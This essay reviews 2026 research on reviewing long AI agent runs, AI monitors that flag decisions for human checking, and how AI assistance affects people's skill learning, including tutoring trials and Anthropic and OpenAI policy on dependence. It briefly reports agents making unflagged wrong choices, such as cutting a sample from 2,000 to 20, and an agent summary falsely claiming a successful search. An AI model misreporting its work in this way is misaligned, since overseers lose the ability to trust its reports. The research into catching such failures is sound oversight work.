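An agent that works overnight may return hundreds of files. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who use agents for runs lasting from a few minutes to more than 19 hours. Nine needed at least an hour to make sense of a typical run.

All twelve had trouble finding out what the agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 when it should have been 2,000. Another confirmed that the agent had followed the agreed plan, but later found an error in how it had done so. A written plan can't cover every choice, so an agent can follow it correctly and still produce a bad result.

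Suh and colleagues built a workspace that displays an agent's run as a branching tree. Each branch shows what the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with its reasons and the resulting files. In a study with 14 researchers, participants reported understanding the agent's decisions better and finding the review less demanding than with an ordinary chat and file list. These are self-reports, and people can feel that they understand a run while missing the decision that spoiled it. One interviewee, whose agent sometimes presented options with reasons, followed its first recommendation 80% of the time. That could reflect good recommendations or a habit of accepting them.

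Another approach is to have a second AI read the record and pick out the decisions a person should check. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on this in software projects. In one experiment, they changed what a program did in ways its existing tests did not detect. For example, a program that was supposed to count only exact matches might instead accept answers with a similar meaning, so its score would no longer mean what the user thinks it does.

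The researchers also tested models on 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent did. The models saw only what came before the objection and had to identify the decision the user objected to. The best score was about 0.52 out of 1. Models usually did better when the researchers first linked each action in the record to the request behind it and to its result. A monitor like this could shorten the review but would miss too much to replace it. The test may even be too easy, because it includes only decisions that a user noticed.

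If the analyst's assistant became an agent that also ordered stock, she could ask it to list the decisions that changed the order, such as leaving out the weeks when the warehouse was closed or choosing one supplier over another. Each entry should link to the data or action behind it, because the agent's account may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a summary that reports a successful product search when the agent had failed to apply the right filters. The analyst can then begin by checking the decisions that would be hardest to undo.

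### Getting people to check

A checkable output is of little use if nobody checks it. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index found that when a conversation produced a finished piece of work, users checked facts less often and were 3.1 percentage points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. Anthropic suggests that people may see no need for questions when the work looks complete, though they may also care less about factual precision when designing a web page than when writing a legal analysis.

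The index also found that users who built on Claude's first answer were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as those who accepted it and moved on. Anthropic therefore advises people to treat the first answer as a starting point. This may be good advice, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because questioning an answer usually continues the conversation, and a longer conversation gives people more chances to question Claude's reasoning.

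A more direct way to catch errors is to build friction into the tool, which designers can also do to preserve learning. One form of friction is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept an AI's answer. The tool might make users wait for the answer, request it, or give their own first. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested such steps with people who estimated the nutritional content of meals. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that the steps made people accept fewer wrong AI answers, but also fewer right ones.

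A waiting period can make people better at keeping their own correct answers but worse at accepting the AI's, leaving their overall accuracy unchanged. In the earlier example, suppose a waiting period meant the person ended up right in 24 of the 30 cases where only the AI was right at first, and in 7 of the 10 where only she was. Her relative self-reliance would rise from 0.4 to 0.7 and her relative AI reliance would fall from 0.9 to 0.8, but she would still get 81 questions right. The change would be worthwhile only if the AI's errors did more harm than her own.

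Forcing functions also tend to be unpopular with users. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A company that picks the design its users prefer may therefore pick the one that catches the fewest errors. Users can also get around a step they dislike. If the analyst had to type her own estimate every Monday before seeing the forecast, she might soon start typing last week's total. It seems better to reserve such steps for forecasts that are likely to be wrong or whose errors would be expensive, such as those for weeks with a bank holiday.

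### Paying people to think

Employers can also change what people gain from checking. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that ordinary pay encourages overreliance even in someone who knows exactly how good the AI is. In their model, a person accepts the AI's answer when

A ≥ H − e / (R + P)

Here A is the AI's chance of being right, H is the person's own chance if they do the work, e is the cost of that effort, R is the reward for a right answer and P is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose the person would be right 80% of the time and the AI 75%, the effort costs 1 penny, and R and P add up to 10 pence. The person then accepts any AI answer with at least a 70% chance of being right. They accept this one, although their own would be more likely to be right, because five more percentage points of accuracy aren't worth the effort.

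The researchers tested a remedy with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose either to accept the answer or to solve the problem themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus a 3 pence bonus if they had solved the problem themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus a 6 pence bonus if they had solved the problem themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

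| | Ordinary pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people were better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer outright. But many participants with the flat bonus chose to solve a picture and then submitted the AI's answer anyway. Some had probably looked at the picture and agreed, but others admitted they did it for the bonus. The targeted bonus worked better because it paid for effort where the AI was likely to be wrong.

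The gain in accuracy is less convincing. Holstein and colleagues report that the one-point overall improvement was statistically significant, but they give its size as 0.09 standard deviations, which would normally be far too small to distinguish from chance with 60 people in each group. The result seems to depend on how they weighted the data. People with the targeted bonus also found the task more demanding and completed fewer pictures. Multiplying the averages suggests they got about 15 pictures right in the five minutes, compared with 16 on ordinary pay and 17 with the flat bonus. A hospital might be more willing than a company that sorts customer emails to handle fewer cases in return for better decisions.

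Paying for each check could lead to similar gaming at work. If the retail chain paid the analyst for every error she found, she might report trivial ones. Her manager could instead set aside time for a thorough check in the weeks when the assistant is least reliable. In the model's terms, this makes the effort less of a burden for her without giving her a reason to pretend.

### Checking requires skill

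Better evidence and better incentives won't help someone who can't recognise the mistake. For one researcher interviewed by Suh and colleagues, a single wrong condition in the agent's code invalidated an entire experiment. He caught the error only because he knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious. A beginner with the same files and the same bonus would probably have accepted the result.

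Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, argue that AI leads professionals into neighbouring fields where they can't judge the output. They think the risk is greatest in fields a person partly knows. The analyst probably wouldn't approve a legal contract by herself, but she might approve a new statistical method for the forecast because she recognises most of the terms. Waiting periods and reminders don't solve this, because they assume people know when they can't judge the output.

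Yang and Ma propose giving the AI a profile of the user's strong, mixed and weak fields. The AI interrupts little in strong fields. In weak ones, it discloses more uncertainty and warns users that they may not be able to judge the answer. Yang and Ma tested four models on exam questions with two opposite profiles. The models intervened on 3% of computing questions and 90% of humanities questions when given the profile of a language-technology specialist. When given a literature professor's profile, they intervened on all computing questions and no humanities questions.

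This shows that models can follow a profile. The test had no human participants, so it can't show whether the warnings help anyone make better decisions. The proposal also depends on an accurate profile, and a person who overestimates her knowledge of statistics will probably overstate it in the profile. The AI is supposed to compare the profile with the user's requests, but a well-worded request may come from a saved template and not reflect what the user knows.

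A profile could also go out of date. If the analyst stops making forecasts, she may lose her sense of what a normal week looks like, while her profile still lists forecasting as a strength. She could still confirm that every figure matches its source row, because that takes little knowledge of the business. But she would be less likely to notice that a correctly calculated baseline was far too high for the first week after a holiday. The company needs someone who still makes forecasts, either the analyst or a colleague, to do that check.

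## Giving help without replacing practice

A company that wants its staff to catch bad forecasts needs people who have learned to forecast well. An AI assistant can help with that learning or take its place. Suppose the analyst must estimate how much a bank holiday will raise sales of garden furniture. She could ask the assistant for a figure, get 15% and type it in. Or she could write down 8%, ask what she has overlooked, learn that last year's holiday fell in much colder weather, and work out a new figure herself. The two forecasts might be equally good, but only the second approach gives her practice at judging a holiday's effect on sales.

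Teachers use the term "scaffolding" for help that supports a person's own attempt, such as a hint or a question, and that the teacher can withdraw later. Researchers have tested whether AI can provide scaffolding, and what happens when it gives answers instead.

### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that lets a program do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, with written instructions and web search. Half of them also had an assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI that tested whether they could find errors, read code and explain how Trio works.

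The AI group scored about 50% on the quiz and the control group about 67% (P = 0.01). The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group did not finish significantly faster (P = 0.39), partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant. However, four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time on the second task, while everyone in the AI group completed it.

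The assistant might save more time in a real job than in the main experiment. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster because many people in the control group struggled with Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Before the main experiment, Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints, which most employers don't provide.

The researchers think the controls learned more because they got stuck more often. The median control ran into three errors and the median AI user into one, and the groups' quiz scores differed most on questions about finding errors. People who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as those who pasted it.

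From screen recordings, the researchers sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| Pattern | What people did | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Asked for the code and pasted it | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Asked a question or two, then delegated the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Iterative debugging | Had the AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
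| Generation, then comprehension | Got the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve people who used the assistant to understand the library averaged about 69%, slightly more than the controls. The other twelve averaged about 33%. This gap is weaker evidence for asking questions than it looks, because the groups had only two to seven people, and the 86% comes from a group of two. Shen and Tamkin also didn't assign anyone to a pattern, so someone who already half understood this kind of programming could have asked better questions and would probably have done well on the quiz anyway.

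Still, the two people who got the code first and then asked about it worked almost exactly like those who delegated, apart from their follow-up questions. If the questions caused the difference, the analyst could let the assistant calculate an adjustment and still learn by asking it to explain the 15% figure. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign who asks such questions. They would also need participants with a reason to learn, because these programmers were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as possible. An employee who will need Trio again next week might pay more attention.

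### A plain chatbot and a guided tutor

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial that assigned the kind of help at random. It involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the pupils practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had practised.

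The researchers varied only the practice. Some classes had their books and notes. Others also had a plain chatbot running GPT-4, or a tutor built on the same model. Teachers had given the tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and its instructions told it to offer hints without revealing the answer. The average scores out of 100, adjusted for differences such as earlier grades, were:

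| Help during practice | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about five points out of 100. The tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its pupils scored no better or worse on the exam than pupils who had only books.

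The chatbot could have lowered exam scores by teaching wrong methods, since it answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. To test this, Bastani and colleagues checked whether pupils did worse on exam problems that resembled the ones the chatbot usually got wrong. Its errors in reasoning clearly lowered practice scores but had no significant effect on scores for the matching exam problems. Exam scores more likely fell because pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch", most often asking it "What is the answer?"

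The study was published in a journal in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, a title that attributes the harm to the plain chatbot. It doesn't show which guardrail mattered, because the tutor both withheld answers and had the teachers' solutions. Pupils learned no more from the tutor than from their books, but a designer who saw only the practice scores would have thought it a great success. A current model would rarely get school maths wrong, so pupils who copied its answers would do better on practice problems and have even less reason to work through them.

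### What support workers kept

Some people have learned from an AI that gave them answers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied customer-support workers who resolved about 15% more problems per hour with an AI that suggested replies in customer chats. The AI occasionally failed for a few minutes or a few hours. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) notes that during these outages, workers who had used the AI still handled chats faster than before they first had it.

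This benefit grew over time. Chats were hardly shorter than before if an outage came a month after a worker got the AI, but they were clearly shorter after three months. The improvement appeared among workers who had followed many of the suggestions from the start, but not among those who mostly ignored them. The pattern was reversed in the coding trial, where people who took the AI's code without asking about it scored badly.

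One likely reason is that the support workers stayed involved in every chat. They followed only about 38% of the suggestions, so they were judging each one, and they soon saw how the customer reacted. A pupil who copies an answer doesn't get that feedback. Copying also teaches more in some tasks than in others. A clear reply about resetting a password will work for the next customer with the same problem, but the answer to one maths problem won't help with the next. The workers also had months to absorb good replies, while the pupils had only part of a lesson.

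The measures differ as well. Bastani and colleagues graded the pupils' answers, but the support study could measure only how long chats lasted during outages, and a shorter chat isn't necessarily a better one. Outages were also rare, and the chats during them may have been unusual. The result is good evidence that these workers hadn't become helpless without the AI, but weaker evidence that they had become more skilled.

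Other evidence suggests that people can learn from good examples. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier experiment in which participants practised writing cover letters with a tool that showed them high-quality AI-written examples. These participants put in less effort during practice but later wrote better letters on their own than people who had used web search or received feedback from human editors.

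People's existing knowledge may matter too. Yao describes an experiment in which patent lawyers did a task without AI after a three-month study period. Senior lawyers who had used AI during that period outperformed the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did not on average, but they were more likely to score either well or poorly than juniors who hadn't. The researchers think that AI taught some of the juniors and did the work for others. An average can hide both effects, and the analyst's manager can't assume that an assistant that improves an experienced forecaster will also improve the analyst.

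### How long people try first

If practice is what matters, how much people do before asking for help may be more important than how often they ask. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) examined this in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. They had 124 people solve logic puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to a simulated AI, and then alone again. Each request to the AI revealed the correct position of one object. Participants earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in another.

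All three groups improved between the first and last rounds. People without the AI placed 1.95 more objects correctly per minute, people with the expensive AI 1.66 more and people with the cheap AI 1.32 more. One would expect this order if help displaced practice. But the difference between no AI and cheap AI was significant only by a lenient standard (P < 0.10, one-sided test). Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did, which makes any effect harder to detect.

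Wu and colleagues also measured what share of their time on each puzzle people spent working alone before first asking for help. People who worked alone for longer improved more. The number of requests made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for time alone and initial ability. Participants chose when to ask, so the link may partly reflect motivation. Kewenig and colleagues describe a more direct test, in which students had to generate ideas before consulting an AI. These students did no better at first, but made the largest gains on a later task without the AI.

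This supports having the analyst write down her own total before she opens the assistant's forecast. She would get practice, but her final forecasts would be slightly less accurate if answering first has the same effect as in the diagnosis studies. That tradeoff would be reasonable in an ordinary week but perhaps not before the Christmas orders.

Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site did not record who used AI, so Yao looked for signs it might leave: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries after an error. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed this pattern more strongly gained less in contest rating. A difference of one standard deviation in the pattern was associated with a gain about 18 points smaller, or 6% of the average gain.

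There was no significant link among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among those who had started on Codeforces in the AI era and reached the university finals, the users who shifted most towards the pattern were on higher-scoring teams, though this result narrowly missed significance (P = 0.055). Yao suggests that weaker users let AI replace their practice, while those who passed the supervised qualifying rounds used it to practise better.

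That fits the experiments, but the pattern is an uncertain sign of AI use. A programmer who is simply improving will also solve more problems at the first attempt, and the shift in practice did not closely coincide with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. Codeforces contests are also unsupervised, so some people may have used AI to raise their ratings. And people who reach an elite final are those whose practice worked, whatever their method.

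### Adding effort on purpose

Designers can also add friction so that people do enough of the work to learn from it or remember it.

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six kinds of friction on 24 people. Each person wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words: one with each kind, one with an ordinary chatbot and one without AI. After each paragraph, they rated how strongly they felt that the writing was their own:

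| Version | What the writer had to do | Ownership (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Nothing extra | 2.00 |
| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys to see the reply | 3.00 |
| User Echo | Draft an answer before seeing the AI's | 3.04 |
| Timer Lockout | Move a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds | 3.21 |
| Less is More | Work with one sentence per reply | 3.38 |
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words and get about half as many back | 3.92 |
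| Elenchus | Work from the AI's questions, because it gave no answers | 4.25 |
| No AI | Write alone | 4.71 |

The writers later tried to reproduce their paragraphs from memory. They scored 0.38 out of 1 for the paragraph written with the ordinary chatbot, about 0.78 with Elenchus and 0.88 for the one they had written alone. Most kinds of friction improved recall, but User Echo did not, even though it made people answer first.

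All six also increased the workload, and on average each took longer than writing without AI. For a short paragraph that needs no research, people would have finished sooner, remembered more and felt more ownership without the chatbot. Friction makes more sense on tasks where the AI contributes something people can't easily supply themselves.

The extra effort also has to go into the task. People who had to hold down four keys or race a timer complained about managing the interface, and one said the sudden loss of information took attention away from developing ideas. One writer got around a 20-word minimum by typing strings of single letters, and another pasted the AI's earlier text back into the request.

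A tool that only asks questions can also give too little help, especially to beginners. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a semester-long trial in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback. The odds that students revised their work were about three times higher when the AI told them what to change than when it only prompted them to reflect. A new analyst who has never adjusted for a bank holiday may need to see a worked example before a question like "What have you overlooked?" is useful.

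Microsoft researchers tested a form of scaffolding that organises the work before the AI starts writing. In Kewenig and colleagues' experiment, 297 American workers each wrote two business briefs with GPT-5.3. For the first brief, half of them used a version that turned their initial request into a set of choices. They specified the reader, the message and the result they wanted, then chose how to analyse the problem and structure the text. The others used an ordinary chat window, as everyone did for the second brief.

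The scaffolded group wrote better briefs both times. An AI judge put the difference at 0.09 points on a four-point scale for the first brief and 0.07 for the second. In a comparison of 107 of the 594 briefs, human raters found much larger differences of 0.44 and 0.43. But they saw the texts with their original formatting, and the scaffolded briefs had more headings. The researchers had removed the formatting for the AI judge because it affected the scores, so layout may have impressed the human raters too.

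As with forcing functions, the version people liked less led to better work. People rated the AI as less helpful when it came with the scaffold, felt less in control and reported a heavier workload. They also spent 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 without it. On the second brief, both groups took about 11 minutes, but the people who had used the scaffold gave the AI clearer goals and divided the task into more steps.

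Three days later, 65% of the returning scaffolded workers could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the returning workers who had used the ordinary chat window. Only about half of the participants came back for this test, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Because both groups still had the AI for the second brief, the experiment shows that people can learn to work better with an AI, at least for the next half hour, but not that they became better writers. In *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (2026), a three-year report from an introductory computing course, students following a scaffolded procedure often modified and verified what the AI gave them, but using AI gave no detectable advantage in essay scores. The average score was already about 14.8 out of 16, so there was little room to improve, and the students had used AI mainly for grammar and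 style.

### Two tutoring trials

Two large trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had very different results, even though both tutors coached pupils instead of giving them answers.

*Teaching with Gemini* reports a Google trial in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils in total. Teachers in half the classrooms used Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini assistant, while the rest taught as usual. The researchers asked the first group to use the tool in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Scores in their classrooms rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

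Google DeepMind (2026) equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That implies pupils there usually gain only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year, so the figure is impressive partly because ordinary progress is slow. Some of the gain may also have come from changes other than the software. The teachers received training, and many described moving from lecturing to helping pairs of pupils as they worked.

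Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online learning service Khan Academy, in daily remedial maths sessions at 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move an average pupil up by two or three percentiles. *One Click Away* notes that this is similar to the gain from Khan Academy practice without AI, so the tutor may have added little or nothing.

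The pupils in Tennessee seldom used the tutor. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that it was ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way". By contrast, Google's *Empowering African students and teachers with AI* reports that the average pupil in Sierra Leone used Guided Learning for 15 hours in eight weeks, or almost two hours a week. LA School Report describes another American tutoring programme in which students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week, but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another.

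The contrast between Sierra Leone and Tennessee suggests that a tutor needs a place in the lesson and a teacher who makes sure that pupils use it. But the two trials also differ in country, length, pupils and ordinary teaching, so nobody can attribute the gap to hours of use alone. Use in class doesn't guarantee a gain either. In Turkey, pupils used the guided tutor in supervised lessons and did no better on the exam than those with books. A "learning mode" that the analyst has to switch on herself would probably get little use, as Khanmigo did. Her manager would do better to give it a fixed place in her work, such as the monthly forecast.

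### Measuring what people have learned

Nobody can tell how skilled a person is from work they did with an AI. If the assistant's forecasts are right 90% of the time and the analyst accepts them all, hers will be right 90% of the time too, whether she could have managed 80% alone or only 10%. In Turkey, the pupils with the plain chatbot did much better in practice than those with books, but worse on the exam. Wu and colleagues found the same problem when they used people's performance midway through the experiment to predict how they would do alone at the end. The prediction was too high for people who had asked the AI for help and too low for those who hadn't.

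Asking people what they have learned is no more reliable. In Bastani and colleagues' study, pupils who used the plain chatbot did not notice that it had harmed their learning, and those who used the guided tutor believed they had done better on the exam when they had not.

Researchers therefore need to test people without the AI, ideally before and after a period of use, and compare them with people who practised without it. If K₀ is a person's unassisted skill at the start and K₁ their skill at the end, the effect of the AI is

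(K₁ − K₀ with AI) − (K₁ − K₀ without AI)

For example, suppose the analyst's unaided forecasts miss actual sales by 20% on average when she starts and 15% a year later, while a colleague who never had an assistant goes from 20% to 10%. If the two are otherwise comparable, the assistant has halved the analyst's improvement, from ten percentage points to five. She hasn't lost any skill, and without the colleague for comparison she would probably conclude that the assistant had done her no harm. Most of the experiments on learning concern this kind of slower progress, not deskilling.

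The timing of the test also matters. Fan stresses the old distinction between performance, which is what people can do during practice, and learning, which lasts after a delay and carries over to new problems. An immediate test can overstate learning when people still remember an answer they have just seen. It can understate the ability of people who have just lost their assistant, as in the experiments on persistence. It can also understate the value of friction, since harder practice often produces more lasting learning.

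A few trials have tested people after a delay, and Fan summarises two with opposite results. In one, with 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, and those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In the other trial, with 120 people, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied the traditional way. The trials differed in more than the delay, so they don't show that an early benefit turns into a later loss.

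The test also has to be truly unassisted. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the next pilot, despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to another platform where they could record participants' screens.

Such tests hardly exist for everyday chatbot use. Companies can analyse millions of conversations, but these don't show what users can do without AI, and the trials that measure this are far smaller. Fan proposes linking consenting users' usage records to later tests taken without AI, and randomly varying whether the assistant gives them answers, hints or feedback.

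The analyst and her manager can do something similar on a small scale. The forecast she makes by hand each month is already an unassisted test, and it comes weeks after the last one. She needs to make each forecast before she sees the assistant's, keep it, and later compare both with actual sales. She will learn little from one month, because an unexpected heatwave can ruin a good forecast, but after a year she will have twelve months to compare.

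## How AI developers set an assistant's default behaviour towards dependence

The analyst's manager can set aside time each month for an unaided forecast. Most people who use an AI assistant have nobody to arrange this, so how much they practise depends partly on how the assistant responds by default. Its developer has already influenced whether it usually answers a request for code with finished code, code with an explanation, or a hint.

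### Who sets the default

People tend to keep the settings they start with. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically. Far more new employees took part than before, although anyone could opt out, and many kept the company's default contribution rate and fund. AI users may well behave the same way, since Anthropic's AI Fluency Index found that they rarely told Claude how to work with them.

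Developers can let businesses and users change an assistant's behaviour. In Claude's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith explain that Anthropic sets the outer limits, a business that builds a product on Claude (an "operator") can change the defaults within them, and users can make further changes if the operator allows it. The retail chain could therefore tell its assistant to give trainees only hints about holiday adjustments, and could stop them from switching this off.

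Operators may limit Claude's help but may not turn Claude against its users' basic interests. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. If an operator limits Claude to giving trainees hints, for example, a trainee would still know that a full answer exists and could ask a colleague for it.

### Reliance that people would endorse

Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should not try to foster reliance on itself if this isn't in the person's genuine interest. They accept forms of reliance that the person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence would be bad for them. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares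 about the person having other sources of it.

It seems right to judge a dependence by its kind, but this standard is hard to apply to a habit. The accountant who delegated his formulas would have endorsed each request, because each one saved him twenty minutes. He might still be dismayed a year later to find that he could no longer write a formula himself. Dependence can also change what a person endorses. Someone who has forgotten how formulas work may no longer care about them, and may approve of an arrangement he would have rejected at the start. The standard doesn't specify whether a person's earlier or later opinion should count.

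In the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith also accept that people can reasonably depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia without being able to verify the information themselves. For this dependence to be healthy, the source has to be reliable, and people's trust has to respond to how reliable it is.

A dependence can meet one of these standards and fail the other. A pupil who copies homework from a model that never makes mistakes is right to trust its answers, but probably wouldn't endorse a dependence that leads to failing the exam. An analyst might be happy never to calculate a baseline again, but keep accepting the model's baselines after an update has made them worse.

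### Keeping the work legible

The constitution asks for legible work mainly so that people can oversee AI. In its guidance on autonomous work, Anthropic notes that because Claude works so quickly, it may need to take active steps to keep its work overseeable. When Claude helps develop other AI models, it should give heavy weight to keeping both its own work and those models legible to humans.

Other passages support legibility less directly. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to acknowledge uncertainty, to volunteer information the user would want, and to show reasoning that reflects what actually led to its answer. An assistant that followed this guidance would state the assumptions behind a forecast.

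Honest work can still be hard to check. The assistant could report every assumption truthfully in a forty-page appendix, and the analyst would be no more likely to find the doubled week. The standard for trust doesn't guarantee that work will be easy to check either, since it allows people to depend on sources they can't easily verify.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values. The most relevant to dependence is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also added defaults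 on supporting agency, and guidance on how models should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what someone wants.

"Act for themselves" could mean acting with an AI's help or without it. A shop manager who gets a working script from an assistant can do something she couldn't do yesterday, but without the assistant she is no more capable than before. An assistant designed to improve what people can do with AI would give her the script, while one designed to improve what they can do unassisted would teach her. Anthropic's endorsement standard at least provides a way to choose between these, by asking which she would want.

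The guidance on memory could help with habits, which can't be detected by an assistant that has access to only one conversation at a time. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could tell the accountant that this is the two hundredth formula he has asked for, and ask whether he would like to try the next one himself. Some users would find this helpful, and others would object to having their requests counted.

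The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), openly discussed this choice, using a request for code as an example. Without other guidance, a model could either explain the code in detail or just deliver something that runs, so it needs a default. To avoid being paternalistic, OpenAI preferred to make as many instructions as possible "guidelines", which users can override implicitly. A model could then treat "I have an exam on this tomorrow" as a reason to explain more. The *Model Spec* also told models not to foster people's emotional reliance in ways that weaken their ties to others.

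OpenAI gave outside developers broad latitude because it expected those who imposed overly restrictive rules on users to be less competitive. Competition is a reasonable protection against annoying products, but it doesn't help much with dependence. Users soon notice when an assistant won't answer and can switch to one that will, but they may not notice that they are losing a skill. Competition could therefore favour the product that does more of their work.

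OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August update with a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits. A user who knows where a model is weak can rely on it less there.

The practical effect of the October revision is uncertain. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. He also complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, and so don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), which cites Reuters.

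Differences between the companies' documents may not lead to very different assistants. In *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), a writer who works on OpenAI's Spec describes trying prompts on both ChatGPT and Claude for a lecture and finding the responses "more similar than different". The comparison was informal, predated the October revision, and did not focus on dependence.

### Three people ask for the same code

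Suppose three employees of the retail chain each ask an assistant for code that combines the sales files from forty shops. A warehouse manager says he needs it for a meeting in an hour. A trainee says she is learning to program and wants to be able to do this herself. The analyst asks for the code without saying why.

The endorsement standard gives clear answers in two of these cases. The manager should get working code, and the trainee should get help with her own attempt, though she might want to see a complete example first.

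The analyst is harder because the assistant has to guess. Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows what a sensible default might be. Suppose that hints waste 5 minutes for someone who only wants the code, while finished code costs a learner practice worth 20 minutes. A third option is to give the code and add one line offering to explain it or to set a similar problem. Reading the offer takes someone who isn't interested 0.2 minutes. Some learners will accept it and others won't, so suppose that their average loss falls to 8 minutes. If 10% of the people who say nothing would want to learn, the average losses in minutes are:

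| Who is asking | Finished code | Hints only | Code with an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, who wants it done | 0 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Trainee, who wants to learn | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| Analyst, who hasn't said | 2 | 4.5 | 1.0 |

For people who haven't said what they want, the offer is the best choice if between about 2% and 38% of them would want to learn. Below that range the assistant should just give the code, and above it hints are better. A general-purpose assistant and one for a programming course should therefore have different defaults, even if they follow the same standard.

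The result depends on how many learners accept the offer. If nearly everyone ignored it, their loss would stay close to 20 minutes. Developers could measure this in a randomized trial.

The assistant could also ask the analyst which she wants, perhaps when she first sets it up or after she has made several similar requests. Asking before every piece of code would be tiresome, and her answer might depend on how busy she is that morning.

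### Why training can pull the other way

A written standard affects users only if the assistant is trained to follow it. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a list of recommendations from a discussion among about 15 people working on AI safety, points out that much of the constitution is deliberately vague, so a great deal depends on the training process. It recommends that Anthropic publish more about that process.

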